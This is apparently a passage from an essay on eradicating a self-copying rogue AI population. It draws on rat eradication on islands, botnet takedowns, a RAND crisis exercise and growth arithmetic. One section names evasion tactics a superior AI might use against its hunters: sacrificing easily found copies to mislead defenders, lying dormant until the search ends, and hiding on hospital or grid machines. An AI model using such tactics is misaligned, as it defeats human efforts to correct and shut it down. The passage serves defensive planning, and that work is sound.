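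Shutting down the network might even make eradication harder, because defenders also use it to find infected machines and send repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI population grows by 50% a period and defenders then remove 40% of it, so that it shrinks by 10% each period. If a shutdown cuts growth to 5% but also cuts removal to 3%, because teams have to travel to each machine, the population will instead grow by almost 2% a period.

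Vermeer suggests using hunters first and then a shutdown to stop any survivors from spreading. That order makes sense because the hunters need the network to reach their targets. He considers AI tools more likely to work than a shutdown or a nuclear pulse, but still highly speculative. He argues that if governments planned together before a crisis, they could act locally and quickly instead of relying on one country to do something drastic to the whole world.

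### When the target outmatches its pursuers

Neither record includes a target that was clearly more capable than the people hunting it. Rats can be cautious, but they do not understand poison. Botnet operators were roughly as clever as their pursuers but had far fewer resources. Some survived because they lived where the police could not arrest them. One could therefore reasonably object that a population of very capable AIs would be unlike both.

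Speed alone could make a large difference. Suppose a population doubles every day and defenders remove copies once a week. It grows 128-fold between removals, so they have to remove more than 99.2% of it each time to make it shrink. If they act every day, they need to remove only more than half each time.

The booters that returned after the first wave did so in a median of 19 hours, and a police team can keep up with that pace. An AI that copied itself in an hour or less, as in the tests by Air and colleagues, might leave defenders no time to deal with the population while it was small.

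Greater skill would cause other problems. An AI that understood the defenders better than they understood it could sacrifice the copies they were good at finding, so that the defenders would conclude their method worked. It could also keep some copies dormant until the search ended. And if it ran on computers that hospitals or power stations needed, people might be unwilling to switch them off.

Outmatched defenders might still be able to remove a rogue AI. Even a very capable AI needs machines and electricity, and a person can unplug a machine without understanding the program on it. But defenders would have to know which machines to unplug and be able to reach them all.

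Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a RAND exercise on a crisis of this kind. Participants played senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's networks. Many participants thought the United States could not handle such an attack with its present capabilities, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the participants' pessimism is not evidence of how likely such a spread is.

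The exercise was more informative about delay. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible, so they could not settle on one until they knew who was attacking. They also wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and said that the United States did not have one. If a rogue population doubles every day, it grows 128-fold during a week spent working out who is responsible.

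Some researchers are more hopeful. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that proposes safeguards for US infrastructure against attacks by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The essay points out that these safeguards, if they worked, would also stop a criminal or hostile state that controlled a superintelligence. That is a good reason to try them, but no past removal is evidence that they would work.

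### A weak agent, a human-level population and a superior one

Computer worms are the best guide to removing an agent that copies itself but is much less capable than the people hunting it. The laboratory worm of 2026 is close to this case. Defenders could not rely on a single patch, as they could against older worms, but they could expect the agent to make many mistakes and to keep using methods that had stopped working.

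If defenders had to wait for owners to clean their machines, then judging by Conficker, infections would fall by about a third a year and some would last for decades. Defenders could do much better if the agent depended on one company's model or one kind of chip, because they could then cut off every copy at once. Reintroduction would still be a risk, as it is on islands, because anyone who kept the code could release it again. If a criminal were directing the agent, the botnet record would also apply.

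For an AI population of roughly human ability, botnets are the better guide to what would happen after the first removal. Defenders should expect the population to repair itself, move and change its methods, perhaps within hours, so they should plan to act repeatedly. They could probably keep it small. Island eradications are the better guide to what removing it completely would require: reaching every machine that can run a copy, removing copies faster than new ones appear, and continuing to search after the count reaches zero. That might be feasible if a capable copy needed a rack of data-centre servers, but it would be very hard if a copy fitted on a gaming graphics card, because millions of people own those.

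Neither record can be used to estimate the odds of removing an AI population more capable than the defenders. Botnets provide a rough upper limit on those odds, because defenders often fail to finish off gangs with fewer resources than their own and should expect to do worse against an opponent that outmatches them. The exception would be a population that could run only on hardware the defenders physically controlled. However clever the AI was, the conditions for clearing an island would then apply until it found a way to run somewhere else.
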